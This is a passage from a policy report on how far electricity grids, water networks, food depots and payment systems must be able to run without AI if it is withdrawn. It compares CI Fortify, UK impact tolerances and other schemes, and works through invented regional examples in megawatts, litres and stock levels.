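PCAST also wanted operators to plan for running in a degraded state for a defined period. Where software normally controls equipment, operators would measure how much of the minimum their local staff could sustain by hand. But PCAST opposed writing target values into regulation. It preferred to have companies report their results, so that public attention and comparison with competitors would push them to improve. Under Perez's proposal, by contrast, a hospital that fell below the minimum would have broken the law.

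### CI Fortify

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the agency responsible for cyber security, asks each operator to work out its own target from its customers' needs. It launched this programme, CI Fortify, in October 2025 to prepare for attacks by foreign states. Operators should be able to cut their vital control systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. The agency defines these as services that Australians need to survive, or that support national security and economic stability. This definition covers more than survival, though the agency accepts that operators may have to let other services lapse for a time.

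CISA launched a voluntary American version in May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) describes how operators should prepare to work in isolation. An operator first identifies its critical customers, such as military bases and lifeline services, and sets the minimum it must deliver to them in an emergency. It then works out which equipment it needs to meet that target, and plans to run safely for weeks to months without vendor support, remote monitoring or cloud software.

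In joint guidance that followed in July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its international partners suggest units for the target, such as megawatts and quality of power, or millions of gallons of water per day. The period is again three months, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*.

The mention of quality matters because an operator can often cut the amount it delivers but not the standard. A city can manage for a while on 60 percent of its normal water, but not if the water is safe only 60 percent of the time. A grid operator can disconnect some customers, but has to keep supply and demand fully in balance for the rest. A minimum service level therefore has to allow a lower amount while keeping the quality standard fixed.

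A target based on critical customers can also leave out everyone else. A power company could meet its target by supplying a hospital and a naval base while homes went without electricity all winter. For an AI withdrawal, the target should start with critical customers and add an amount for every household.

Some operators can't favour critical customers, as CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, pointed out at the launch of the American version, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Energy and transport companies can choose whom to serve when capacity is short, but water systems can't. A water utility needs a target for the whole network or another way to supply the hospital, such as tankers.

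CI Fortify comes close to a ready-made standard for AI withdrawal, but it prepares operators to run a plant cut off from other networks. Cutting the plant off removes any AI that runs in the cloud but leaves any models running on the plant's own computers, which an order covering all machine learning would also remove. An operator that has prepared under CI Fortify can keep its delivery target and three-month period, but has to check that it can still meet the target with the local models switched off.

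### Impact tolerances in UK finance

The impact tolerances that UK financial firms set for their important services can limit both the length and the extent of a disruption. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2022) requires banks and insurers to include a time limit in every tolerance, and expects them to add a measure of extent where useful. For example, a bank might decide that its payment service must not run below 60 percent of normal capacity for more than 24 hours.

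A firm can set its tolerance for a stoppage much as it would in a business impact analysis, by imagining longer and longer stoppages until one would endanger the firm or the financial system. If the danger begins after five days, the tolerance must be less than five days.

Several of the rules would suit planning for an AI withdrawal:

- Firms must ignore the cause and likelihood of a disruption when they set the limit, so a bank can't choose a weaker limit because it thinks a withdrawal is unlikely.
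- The limit applies at peak times as well as on ordinary days.
- Firms should allow for related services failing at the same time, as they might if the services share a model.
- A firm may suspend a service if continuing would do more harm, for example because it can't trust the data.

The last rule is a useful safeguard for any minimum. Without it, a bank whose fallback was sending payments to the wrong accounts might keep using it to reach its 60 percent minimum.

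Planners who set an impact tolerance usually assume that the service will soon recover, but an AI withdrawal may have no known end. The bank in the example would have 24 hours to get its fallback running at 60 percent, and would then have to maintain that level until AI returned or the bank had rebuilt the service. An impact tolerance therefore sets when the fallback must be running and at what level, but not how long it must last.

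The limit also depends on whose harm counts. The Prudential Regulation Authority considers the safety of firms, the protection of insurance policyholders and financial stability. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) also covers intolerable harm to a firm's clients. Neither test fully covers a shopper who can't buy food because a supermarket's bank has failed, so a national planner may need a stricter limit than either regulator.

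Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. A year later, the FCA reported good progress, but recognised that many firms would find it hard to do so after a severe cyberattack or a major outage at a supplier. For a bank that buys its AI from a supplier, a withdrawal is much like a supplier outage, except that it may last longer.

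The four schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | How it states the level | Who sets the level | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez's proposed duty | Enough to keep essential services going | Sectoral rules | The length of the interruption |
| PCAST's objectives | A limit on people without service and on days | Government agencies with each industry | A period that each sector defines |
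| CI Fortify | Amount and quality that critical customers need | Each operator | Weeks to months, or three months in Australia |
| Impact tolerances | A time limit, often with a share of capacity | Each firm | Until the service recovers |

None of the four requires full replacement.

### The case for more than a minimum

A survival minimum depends on people postponing whatever can wait, but some postponed work becomes urgent. Suppose a manufacturer normally delivers 100 pump parts a week to waterworks, 40 to replace broken parts and 60 for routine maintenance. During a withdrawal the waterworks stop routine maintenance, so they need only 40 parts in the first week. But if 5 percent of the overdue pumps break down each week, the waterworks will need 58 parts in the eighth week. By then, about 400 maintenance jobs will also be outstanding, which would require four weeks' normal output of parts.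 Postponing cancer checks, roof repairs and safety inspections has the same effect.

A poor economy also causes deaths. A family that has lost its wages may put off buying medicine or heating its home, and a government that collects less tax may cut health spending. These deaths are easy to overlook when setting a minimum, because they come later and have several causes. Many people could still die this way under a plan that supplies everyone with food and water for three months.

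**Illustration 1: lost output.** Suppose an economy runs at 40 percent of normal output for eight weeks and then recovers at once. It loses 60 percent of its output for 8 of the year's 52 weeks:

60% × 8/52 ≈ 9% of a year's output

At 80 percent of normal output, it would lose much less:

20% × 8/52 ≈ 3% of a year's output

The real loss could be smaller, because people would later buy some of the things they had put off, or larger, because firms that went bankrupt would not reopen. The calculation also treats every lost pound of output alike. Planners would try to cut the least important output first, so losing the first 20 percent should do less harm than losing the next 20. Raising output from 40 to 80 percent would then prevent two thirds of the lost output but more than two thirds of the harm.

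The third argument is that leaders may refuse to order a withdrawal that leaves people with only the means to survive. The threshold for acting, as defined in the opening section, is the harm of withdrawal divided by the harm it would avert.

**Illustration 2: the decision to withdraw.** Suppose officials fear that an AI system will do 1,000 units of harm. If withdrawing it costs 200 units, the withdrawal is worthwhile only when the chance of that harm is above 20 percent:

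200/1,000 = 20%

If a better fallback cuts the cost to 20 units, the threshold falls to 2 percent:

20/1,000 = 2%

A warning that officials judge 10 percent likely to be correct would justify a withdrawal in the second case but not in the first.

However, a tenfold cut in harm could require almost full replacement. If harm were proportional to lost output, a country that could manage 40 percent of normal output without a fallback would have to reach 94 percent with one. A lower level would be enough if planners can cut the least important output first, but nobody has measured how much lower.

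The argument for building more than a survival minimum is weaker when the danger is extreme. If the feared harm were 100,000 units, a withdrawal that caused 200 units of harm would be worthwhile whenever the danger was more than 0.2 percent likely, so a survival minimum would be enough. But leaders may not reason this way, because a withdrawal does immediate harm that voters will blame them for, while the harm it prevents may never become visible. The extra capacity also helps with smaller dangers, which are likely to be more common and may give early warning of larger ones.

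### What a higher level costs

The main objection to full replacement is that it could cost as much as AI saves. Suppose AI lets a dispatch centre that once needed 100 people run with 20. If the centre keeps the other 80 on its payroll in case AI is withdrawn, it saves no wages. If output depends only on the number of staff, a fallback that delivers 40 percent of normal output needs 40 people, or 20 more than the centre employs now. The centre then keeps the savings from 60 of the 80 jobs.

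If a function needs a fallback that can fully replace AI, and AI saves little except wages, its operator might do better to leave the work with people. AI may still be worth having for other reasons, such as faster dispatch.

A reserve could make a higher level cheaper. The 80 former dispatchers could take other jobs and come back to practise for five days a year, a total of 400 working days, or about two full-time jobs. This would work well for a few years, but people forget and retire. New recruits would have to learn a job that nobody does every day, and the reservists' new employers might also need them during the withdrawal.

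Another way to judge the cost is to treat the fallback as insurance. In the first illustration, raising output from 40 to 80 percent saves about 6 percent of a year's output. If the chance of such a withdrawal is 2 percent a year, the average saving is:

2% × 6% ≈ 0.12% of output a year

On this measure alone, a country should pay up to about 0.12 percent of its annual output for the extra capacity. The true limit is higher, because the calculation leaves out the lives saved and the greater freedom to act on a warning. The 0.12 percent figure also depends heavily on the 2 percent, which is a guess.

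PCAST expected its recommendations to cost the government little, since agencies could shift money from existing work. It expected higher costs for companies, depending on how well prepared they already were. Companies' costs for AI fallbacks are likely to vary in the same way. A utility that still has its old control software might reach 90 percent of normal output for the price of a maintenance contract, while one that has scrapped it might struggle to afford 50 percent.

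The first part of the budget probably does the most good. If a withdrawal with no fallback would cost 800 units in the second illustration, the threshold would be 80 percent. A survival minimum that cuts the cost to 200 lowers the threshold by 60 percentage points, while the further cut to 20 lowers it by only 18. A government should therefore bring every function on its list up to the minimum before it pays for more in any of them, also because one function left at zero could stop the others. Once all of them reach the minimum, it can add capacity wherever the next few percent are cheapest.

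### A minimum that rises with time

A rising minimum starts low, while the fallback is weakest and people can live off what they have at home. It then increases as postponed needs become urgent and new staff learn the work.

Disaster planners already use schedules of this kind. The *Community Resilience Planning Guide* from NIST, the US standards institute, helps towns set goals for what should be working again after days, weeks and months. In one example, it allows up to a week to provide emergency food and shelter, two to four weeks to restore reasonable living conditions, and eight to twelve weeks to restore normal capacity. It also warns towns not to promise more than they can achieve.

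Engineers can restore normal capacity after an earthquake by repairing what broke, but AI may not come back after a withdrawal. To return to normal capacity in 12 weeks, an operator would then have to rebuild the function to run without AI in that time. An operator that needs 22 weeks to rebuild should set its minimum for week 12 below normal capacity. Its minimum for the end of the planning period should be no higher than the rebuilt function can deliver.

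A minimum that rises faster than the fallback improves has to draw on stocks.

**Illustration 3: stocks.** Suppose the need for pump parts rises steadily from 40 to 60 percent of normal output over 56 days, roughly as in the maintenance example. Without AI, the factory can make 30 percent of normal output on the first day and 55 percent on the last. The gap shrinks from 10 percent to 5 percent, so it averages 7.5 percent:

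7.5% × 56 days = 4.2 days of normal output

The factory or its customers must have at least that much in store when the withdrawal begins.

The same fallback would need very different stocks under the three positions:

| Minimum service level for 56 days | Stock needed, in days of normal output |
|---|---|
| Constant 40 percent | 1.1 |
| Rising from 40 to 60 percent | 4.2 |
| Constant 60 percent | 9.8 |
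| Full replacement | 32.2 |

A minimum that starts at 40 percent and reaches 60 percent by the end requires less than half the stock of one set at 60 percent throughout. The smaller stock is enough only if the lower early figure is accurate. If the waterworks need 60 percent from the first day, they will have a shortage even when they meet the schedule's initial 40 percent.

The general condition is:

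stock at the start + total output so far ≥ total need so far

Fallback output plus stock must cover need at every moment of the planning period, not just in total by the end. Suppose people need 50 percent of normal water output for 60 days, and the fallback delivers 30 percent for the first 30 days and 70 percent for the next 30. Total output equals total need over the 60 days, but by day 30 the shortage has reached six days of normal output. Water that arrives on day 50 can't help people who needed it on day 20. The planner has to find the largest cumulative shortage at any point in the period and hold at least that much in stock at the start.

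A slow start also increases the stock needed. If the factory in the third illustration makes nothing for the first two days while staff find the old drawings, it needs 4.8 days of normal output in storage instead of 4.2.

Some services can be stored only in small amounts or not at all. Nobody can stockpile phone calls or emergency operations, and batteries can hold only a small part of what a national grid delivers. For these services, the fallback must meet all demand at every moment. If it can't, the operator has to reduce demand, for example by asking people to make only urgent calls.

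The stock also has to be available to the operator that counts on it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that in a crisis operators will compete for fuel, chemicals and help from vendors.

For most lifeline functions, a rising minimum seems the best of the three positions. It costs less than full replacement and covers the postponed needs that a constant survival minimum leaves out. A constant minimum is simpler and is good enough for a planning period of a week or two. Full replacement makes sense where it is cheap or where a partial service would be dangerous.

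### Which output counts as normal

The calculations so far express need and capacity as shares of normal output, but AI may change what is normal. Suppose a factory made 100 units a day before it had AI and now makes 250, and that people need 60 units a day during a withdrawal. Even if the factory brought back its whole former workforce and all its old methods, it would make only 40 percent of today's output. That is far short of full replacement, but still two thirds more than people need to survive.

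A planner could choose either figure as the baseline:

| Baseline | Output with the old workforce back | The 60 units that people need |
|---|---|---|
| Today's 250 units | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| The 100 units made before AI | 100 percent | 60 percent |

The planner should set the minimum service level at the 60 units a day that people need, whatever the factory normally makes. A rule that demanded 40 percent of normal output would have required 40 units a day before AI and would require 100 now, although people's needs haven't changed. If AI doubled current output, the rule would require 200 units, twice the most that people ever produced without AI.

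Today's output is still the right baseline for estimating the economic loss from a withdrawal. People will have taken out loans, signed contracts and planned their pensions expecting 250 units a day, so a fall to 100 would be a severe loss even if everyone had enough to live on. If the whole economy were in this position, restoring everything that people used to do would bring it to only 40 percent of normal output. After eight weeks, it would have lost 9 percent of a year's output, as in the first illustration. The loss from a withdrawal can therefore grow each year even if the fallback's capacity stays the same. This growing loss makes leaders more likely to hesitate, and a planner who tracks only the survival minimum would not see it.

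Full replacement of today's output may then be possible only with other AI, such as an earlier version of the same model. That version might make 220 units a day, which would greatly reduce the losses from a narrow withdrawal, but it would not help if the order covered the whole class of models. The planner could therefore set two levels, one close to today's output if the withdrawal is narrow and another based on need if it is wide.

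Output before AI is mainly useful as evidence of what people can do without it, but that evidence can mislead. Those 100 units came from machines, suppliers and skills that may no longer exist. A grid operator whose control room once managed 50 large power stations may now use AI to coordinate a million home batteries and solar panels. People never ran that grid without AI, so the operator's record before AI doesn't show how well they could.

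Needs may have changed as well. Suppose a health service uses AI to monitor 10,000 patients at home and has closed the wards where it used to treat such patients. If the AI is withdrawn, those patients will need beds or visiting nurses. Even if the service could treat as many patients as it did before AI, it might still fall short.

Some of the work AI does will never have been done by people. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* lists advanced AI among the developments that are making attackers more capable. A utility might come to rely on AI that blocks thousands of attacks a minute, which no team of people could do. Its fallback could be to disconnect its control systems from outside networks, as CI Fortify recommends. The utility would then have far fewer attacks to block, but would need more staff to do by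 hand the work that relied on those connections.

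## Electricity and water: what the minimum is in megawatts and litres

An electricity grid or a water network stops working safely below a certain output, so a fallback with 40 percent of normal capacity will not necessarily deliver 40 percent of the service. The calculations so far assume that it will, because they treat every function as able to run at any level, which is roughly true of a factory.

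An invented region of one million people shows how this affects the minimum. Its electricity demand peaks at 1,500 megawatts (MW). Its waterworks supply 300,000 cubic metres a day, or 300 litres per person, including business use and leaks.

### What AI does on the grid today

Grid operators must keep the electricity generated equal to the electricity used at every moment. The day before, they forecast demand for each hour and how much wind and solar power to expect. They then choose which power stations to have ready, since some take hours to start. During the day they adjust each station's output every few minutes (called dispatch) and keep some capacity in reserve in case the forecasts are wrong.

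Grid operators use AI mostly for forecasting. In August 2025 ERCOT, which manages 90 percent of the load in Texas, was using machine learning to predict, from two hours to a week ahead, how much charge the state's batteries would hold and how much power its large flexible customers would draw. Faster grid calculations, outage forecasts and advice from language models were still only potential uses. Adoption had been slow, partly because staff find it hard to see how a model reaches its answer. Security standards also restrict the use of cloud computing for grid control, which slows the spread of AI but also limits how much a grid can come to rely on a model that someone else can switch off.

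AI use has grown since then. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, though outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is moving towards AI-driven forecasting with Google, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The US energy department is paying for tools to support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

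On 17 September 2026, New York began auditing how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities must report twice a year on how they use AI and whether each model is generative or an older kind of machine learning, with the first reports due within 60 days (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). Neither article mentions a requirement for utilities to show that they can operate without AI. New York could add that requirement to the same reports.

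Most of the grid's essential tasks still have a method that doesn't need AI:

| Task | What AI does | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand | Learns from weather, meter readings and past demand | Records of similar days, adjusted by experienced staff |
| Forecast wind and solar power | Predicts the weather and the output it will produce | Weather models based on physics |
| Dispatch power stations | Little so far | Ordinary optimisation software, or instructions by telephone |
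| Estimate the charge in batteries | Predicts it hours or days ahead | Current readings and cautious assumptions |
| Respond to a sudden shortage | Nothing essential | Automatic switches with fixed settings |

Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, points out that energy systems have used AI for decades. ERCOT counts linear regression as machine learning, although it can be as simple as a straight line relating demand to temperature. A withdrawal order that bans all machine learning could therefore remove the older forecasting formula that a utility planned to fall back on. The utility would still be allowed to look up demand on a similar day last year.

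### Why operators cut customers off

A grid can't deliver lower-quality electricity to everyone the way a post office can deliver letters a day late. In most power stations, a turbine turns a generator at a speed that sets the frequency of the electricity, 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. If customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the generators slow down, according to Basler Electric, a maker of control equipment. If the frequency falls by about 5 percent, power stations start to disconnect to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage and can black out the whole grid within seconds.

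Operators can reduce demand by a few percent by lowering the voltage slightly. Beyond that, they have to disconnect some customers so that the rest receive a normal supply. This is called load shedding, and *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability*, guidance from the North American reliability body MRO, treats it as a last resort.

The fastest power cuts are automatic. A relay measures the grid's frequency and disconnects circuits when it drops below a set value. *UFC 3-540-02N*, a US Department of Defense engineering manual, describes relays that do this automatically, in two to five steps, because frequency can fall faster than a person can react. These relays follow fixed rules, so they would keep working even if an order removed all machine learning. For slower shortages, MRO says that many control rooms have software that shows the load on each circuit and rotates the cuts.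 Operators practise with it in regular drills.

In a sudden electricity shortage, NESO, which operates Britain's national grid, can tell local networks to cut up to 20 percent of demand at five minutes' notice, and another 20 percent at a day's notice. In a prolonged shortage, the UK government can order rota disconnections under its *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* (updated April 2026). Customers would typically lose power for about three hours a day, according to Energy Networks Association's *How planned emergency power cuts would work*.

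National Grid's *Rota load disconnections* says that sites protected in the slower process include air traffic control centres and some major hospitals with emergency departments, and that organisations must apply for this status. Homes are not protected, even those on the register of vulnerable customers. The NESO rules protect no one in the fast process. If AI is withdrawn without notice and the grid runs short the same evening, a hospital could lose its supply, so it still needs its own generator.

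### How much power 225 MW of critical load requires

Critical customers in the region, such as hospitals, waterworks and telephone exchanges, use 15 percent of peak demand, or 225 MW. The survival minimum is higher because operators usually disconnect whole feeders, the circuits that carry power from a substation to a group of customers. A hospital may share its feeder with 2,000 homes and a shopping centre, which stay on as long as the hospital does. The UK Government calls the electricity these other customers use "associated load".

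The amount that must stay on depends on how much of the load on these shared feeders is critical:

load that must stay on = critical load ÷ critical share of the load on those feeders

If critical customers use half of the power on their feeders, 450 MW must stay on, which is 30 percent of peak demand. If they use a quarter, 900 MW must stay on. If they are spread evenly, using 15 percent of the power on every feeder, the operator can't switch off any feeder without cutting off a critical customer.

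In Britain, only about a tenth of electricity demand seems to be outside the rota for disconnections. An older NESO document divides each local network into 18 rota blocks of 5 percent, which add up to 90 percent. National Grid's *Rota Load Disconnection*, a public dataset, lists the block for each postcode and marks sites with the letter V if they are protected or share a circuit with a protected site. A planner elsewhere could ask for the same data instead of guessing what share of demand is critical.

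Assume that the region has to keep 450 MW on. The other 1,050 MW goes on the rota, and those customers bear the whole shortage:

| Supply available | Shortage at peak | Hours a day without power for customers on the rota |
|---|---|---|
| 1,350 MW (90%) | 150 MW | 3.4 |
| 1,200 MW (80%) | 300 MW | 6.9 |
| 900 MW (60%) | 600 MW | 13.7 |
| 450 MW (30%) | 1,050 MW | 24 |

The table's figures are for demand that stays at its peak all day, so on most days the cuts would be shorter. But the cuts could save less electricity than planned, because heaters and refrigerators use more than usual after the power returns.

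With 450 MW the hospitals stay open, but most homes have no electricity for three months. In winter many people would have no heating, and patients who depend on medical equipment at home would need to move. Supplying 90 percent of peak demand limits the cuts to a few hours, which most households can manage. The region can reasonably set its minimum service level at 1,350 MW at peak, falling with demand at other times, for the three months suggested earlier for lifeline functions. The planner should assume that those months include the coldest or hottest part of the year.

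### Could older forecasting carry the normal load?

Withdrawing AI would leave the power stations, fuel and wires in place. On today's grids the operator would mainly lose some forecast accuracy, and could make up for that by holding more reserve. A minimum of 90 percent would therefore be less expensive to meet than if power stations had shut down.

To estimate how much, suppose that with AI the typical error (the standard deviation) is 30 MW for demand and 40 MW for wind and solar. Older methods double both. If the two errors are independent, they partly cancel out:

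with AI: √(30² + 40²) = 50 MW

without AI: √(60² + 80²) = 100 MW

An operator that holds three times the typical error in reserve needs 150 MW with AI and 300 MW without it. If the errors follow a bell curve, this reserve runs out in about one of every 740 hours.

Keeping a megawatt of reserve ready might cost $15 an hour. The extra 150 MW would then cost about $4.9 million over 90 days, or $5 per resident. If the region uses 1,000 MW on average and pays $60 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about $130 million over the same period, so the extra reserve adds about 4 percent. These prices and errors are invented, but the cost would still be modest if it were three times as high.

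But if the region has only 1,650 MW of power stations, it can't hold more than 150 MW in reserve at peak. Without AI, that reserve would run out in about one in 15 peak hours, and the operator would have to cut some customers off each time. Factories that agree in advance to stop work at short notice could provide the extra 150 MW of reserve.

During a severe cold spell, there may be no reserve power left to buy at any price. Kroposki gives the Texas winter peak in February 2021 as 69 gigawatts, compared with 57 in a typical winter and 67 in an extreme one. Withdrawing AI in such a week would be much more dangerous than in April, so an official who can choose the date should consult the grid operator before setting it.

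Older methods may also get worse over time. A National Grid manager told the trade publication Power Technology that wind and solar power make traditional forecasting less effective, according to an article on Verdict's website. The article also reports that older models' errors, in the hundreds of megawatts, are becoming larger and more frequent. The weather forecasts these models use are changing too. *Load Forecasting Initiative*, from the power industry research institute EPRI, describes AI weather models as an emerging alternative to physics-based ones. If weather services stopped running the physics-based models, a utility's older forecast would lose its main input.

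A utility can guard against this by running the older forecast every day alongside the AI and recording the errors of both. This costs little, keeps staff in practice and shows how much reserve the utility would need if the AI were withdrawn. Most grids today could probably meet normal demand with older forecasting and larger reserves, except in the weeks when spare capacity is lowest. That may no longer be true once a grid relies on AI to coordinate a million home batteries.

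### Restarting after a blackout

Losing AI forecasts is unlikely to black out a whole grid, but a long withdrawal could coincide with a storm that does. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to run their pumps and fans before they can generate any. Restarting a grid after a blackout, called a black start, therefore begins with the few stations that can start alone, such as hydroelectric plants and gas turbines with their own diesel generators. They send power to the next station, and the operator reconnects customers in small groups so that demand never exceeds supply.

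A common rule of thumb is to reconnect load in steps of no more than about 5 percent of the generation already running. With 100 MW running, the region's operator could reconnect one 5 MW feeder at a time. The work is slow, but people can do it with a written plan and telephones or radios that still work.

The North American standard EOP-005 requires grid operators to have a restoration plan and to test each black-start unit at least once every three years. Britain's restoration standard requires its grid operator to be able, by the end of 2026, to restore 60 percent of demand in every region within a day and all of it within five days. Under the British standard, this region would have to be able to restore 900 MW within a day.

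ERCOT lists restoration after a blackout among the possible uses of machine learning in the power industry. A grid operator that adopts such a tool should keep its written restoration plan and hold at least one full drill a year without it.

### How many litres people need

Water utilities rely on AI even less than power companies do. If an order removed AI today, the region's operators could probably keep supplying 300,000 cubic metres a day using tank levels, fixed pump rules and experience. A minimum fallback capacity matters once a utility lets AI run the network and cuts the staff who could run it themselves.

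The best-known minimum for water is 15 litres per person per day for drinking, cooking and basic hygiene. It comes from Sphere (2018), an association that sets standards for disaster relief. Sphere accepts 7.5 litres for a short time in the worst phase of a drought, but says 50 litres may be the lowest acceptable amount for people in cities in middle-income countries.

The World Health Organization published a separate review of the evidence, by Howard, Bartram and colleagues (2020), in *Domestic water quantity, service level and health*. They link the amount people use to how easily they can get it:

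| Access to water | Typical use per person per day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A source up to 1,000 metres away | No more than about 20 litres | Drinking and cooking, but not bathing or laundry at home |
| One tap at the home or close by | About 50 litres | Bathing and laundry as well |
| Several taps with continuous supply | More than 100 litres | All household needs, including extra washing during an outbreak of disease |

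For drinking alone, they recommend 5.3 litres per person, enough for a breastfeeding woman who is moderately active in hot weather. The 20-litre figure is based on experience and expert opinion, because there is too little evidence to calculate how much water people need for cooking and hygiene. PreventionWeb's *A wake-up call for water supply* notes that 20 litres is a bucketful and that such guidelines seem to reflect what people can carry more than what keeps them healthy.

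UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, sets a minimum of 20 litres per person per day once the emergency phase is over. Hospitals, clinics and schools need additional water. A planner could use 15 litres for the first few days and 20 after that, but these figures are for people who collect water in containers. Most residents of a modern city have only flush toilets, so they would need more.

### Why a pipe network can't run at 5 percent

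At 15 litres each, one million people need 15,000 cubic metres of water a day, or 5 percent of what the region's waterworks normally supply. A utility that pumped only this amount into its pipes would fail to deliver it, for several reasons.

**Leakage.** Suppose that 20 percent of the normal supply, or 60,000 cubic metres a day, leaks out. Leakage depends mainly on pipe pressure, so it continues even when people use less. Cutting the pressure by a third reduces it to about 40,000 cubic metres a day, still more than twice the 15,000 that people need to survive.

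Water pipes need enough pressure to keep dirty groundwater from flowing in through cracks. American utilities commonly aim to keep at least 20 pounds per square inch throughout the network, enough to raise water about 14 metres. If they lose that pressure, they often have to tell customers to boil their water. Homes on hills and upper floors lose their supply first.

Fighting a serious fire might take 60 litres of water a second for two hours. The full 15,000 cubic metres a day averages only 174 litres a second, so three such fires at once would exceed it. The total volume is small enough for a full storage tank to supply, but only if the pipes are large enough and under pressure.

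Sphere's 15 litres per person includes no water for flushing toilets. One flush takes about six litres, and sewers need a steady flow of water to carry waste away. With only 15 litres each, toilets and sewers would start to block, which would soon cause a worse health problem than thirst in the region.

A utility also can't hold each household to 15 litres while the taps work. It can ask people not to water gardens or wash cars, but Howard and colleagues' figures suggest that homes with several working taps will use about 100 litres per person. A realistic minimum for the pipe network is therefore:

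| Use | Cubic metres a day |
|---|---|
| Homes, at 100 litres per person | 100,000 |
| Hospitals, food factories and other essential users | 20,000 |
| Leakage, with pressure cut by a third | 40,000 |
| Total | 160,000 |

This is 53 percent of normal supply, more than ten times the survival need. The figure for essential users is a guess that a utility can replace with its own meter readings. Engineers would also have to check that water still reaches the highest homes at the reduced pressure.

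Supplying each district for only a few hours a day would save more water, just as rotating power cuts save electricity. Howard and colleagues note that people with intermittent supply tend to use less water and store it at home, which can affect their health. Leakage also stops while a pipe is empty. But an empty pipe can fill with dirty water, whereas an electricity feeder is in the same condition after a three-hour cut as before, so rotating the water supply is a last resort for a network built to stay full.

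### Tankers or reduced pressure

Tankers avoid the problems of the pipe network and can, in principle, deliver 15 litres per person per day. If each tanker carries 15 cubic metres and makes five trips a day, it delivers 75 cubic metres a day. The region would therefore need 200 tankers, about 400 drivers working in two shifts, and filling stations that can handle 1,000 loads a day.

People also have to collect the water. Sphere allows at most 250 people per tap, so one million people need at least 4,000 taps. Each household should be within 500 metres of a water point and queue for less than 30 minutes. A family of four would carry home 60 litres (60 kilograms) a day. Sphere also warns against dividing the water delivered by the population, because some people may receive much less than the average.

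Running the pipes at reduced pressure would probably cost less than using tankers and deliver far more water. At $100 a trip, tankers would cost $100,000 a day, or $9 million over three months. Sixty extra operators at $400 a day each would cost $24,000 a day, or about $2.2 million over the same period. If the utility already has the pumps, chemicals and power, those operators could supply 100 litres per person at the tap, and toilets and hydrants would still work.

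The operators must be trained before the withdrawal, while a government might hire tankers afterwards. But 200 tankers clean enough for drinking water would be hard to find if other regions needed them at the same time. It makes more sense to keep a small number for hospitals and for districts where the pipes fail.

### The lowest workable level

Both systems have a lowest workable level, the smallest output at which they can run safely. A planner can calculate what people need and still set the minimum too low, because it also has to satisfy this condition:

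minimum service level ≥ the larger of what people need and the lowest workable level

| | Electricity at peak | Water per day |
|---|---|---|
| Normal output | 1,500 MW | 300,000 m³ |
| Survival need | 225 MW (15%) | 15,000 m³ (5%) |
| Lowest workable level | 450 MW (30%) | 160,000 m³ (53%) |
| Suggested minimum for three months | 1,350 MW (90%) | 160,000 m³ (53%) |

The suggested minimum for electricity is far above the workable level because homes need power too, and because supplying 90 percent without AI should cost little more than supplying 30 percent. For water, the minimum is the workable level.

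A fallback below the workable level may be much less useful than its percentage of normal supply suggests. Suppose a shift without AI shows that the water utility can deliver 120,000 cubic metres a day. This is 40 percent of normal and eight times the survival need, but below the workable level of 160,000. If the operators spread the water across the whole network, tanks will run dry and pressure will fail in the highest districts. They could instead close off a quarter of the region, keep the rest at the workable level, and send 50 tankers to the 250,000 people without piped water. The closed districts would have no water for hydrants or toilets.

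Before a withdrawal, the utility can either raise the fallback's capacity by training more operators or lower the workable level by reducing leakage. Halving leakage would cut the network's need from 160,000 to 140,000 cubic metres a day, and would save water even if nobody withdraws the AI.

A power company can lower its workable level in a similar way. If it gives the largest hospitals and waterworks their own feeders, so that critical customers use three quarters of the power on the feeders that must stay on, the load on those feeders falls from 450 to 300 MW. This helps little while older forecasting methods can support almost the whole load, but it would matter a great deal in a region where the fallback could supply only 400 MW.

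## Food distribution and payments: what the minimum is in tonnes and transactions

Food distribution and payments can both run at almost any fraction of their normal volume, unlike a water network, which needs pressure, or a power grid, which needs supply to match demand. A food depot that ships half its usual load still feeds people, and a bank can approve some purchases while refusing others. In both functions, AI mostly makes choices that people once made more crudely, such as how much pasta to send to a shop or which payments look like fraud, so the fallback consists largely of simpler rules.

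### How a packet of pasta reaches the shelf

A supermarket chain forecasts how many packets of pasta each shop will sell tomorrow. Ordering software subtracts what the shop already has and orders the difference from a depot. Workers or robots there gather the cases, routing software assigns the cases to a lorry, and shop staff put the packets on the shelf.

| Step | What AI does | What remains without it |
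|---|---|---|
| Forecast sales | Learns from past sales, weather, holidays and promotions | Last week's sales, adjusted by the shop's manager |
| Order stock | Turns the forecast into an order for each product | A fixed order, or a count of what is on the shelf |
| Pick goods in the depot | Helps robots recognise items, and may decide where to store them | People with printed lists, if they can reach the goods |
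| Plan lorry routes | Predicts journey times and combines loads | Ordinary route-planning software, or the same round every day |
| Fill shelves | Very little | Shop staff |

The depot is the hardest step to do by hand. Some automated depots put each pallet wherever there is space, and only the software records where it is. In the most tightly packed depots, robots run over a grid of stacked boxes with no aisles for people. The robots may follow fixed rules, which an order against machine learning would not affect, but a chain has to check this with the supplier beforehand.

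A witness told a UK Parliament committee that nine companies sell 94.5 percent of Britain's retail food through 131 distribution hubs. Around 12,000 supermarkets rely on these hubs, according to NDTV's *UK Food Supply At Risk From War Or Climate Shocks, Report Warns*. On average, each hub serves about 90 supermarkets and half a million people, so the region would have two hubs. If people could not work in one of them, the region would lose half its supply until someone found another building.

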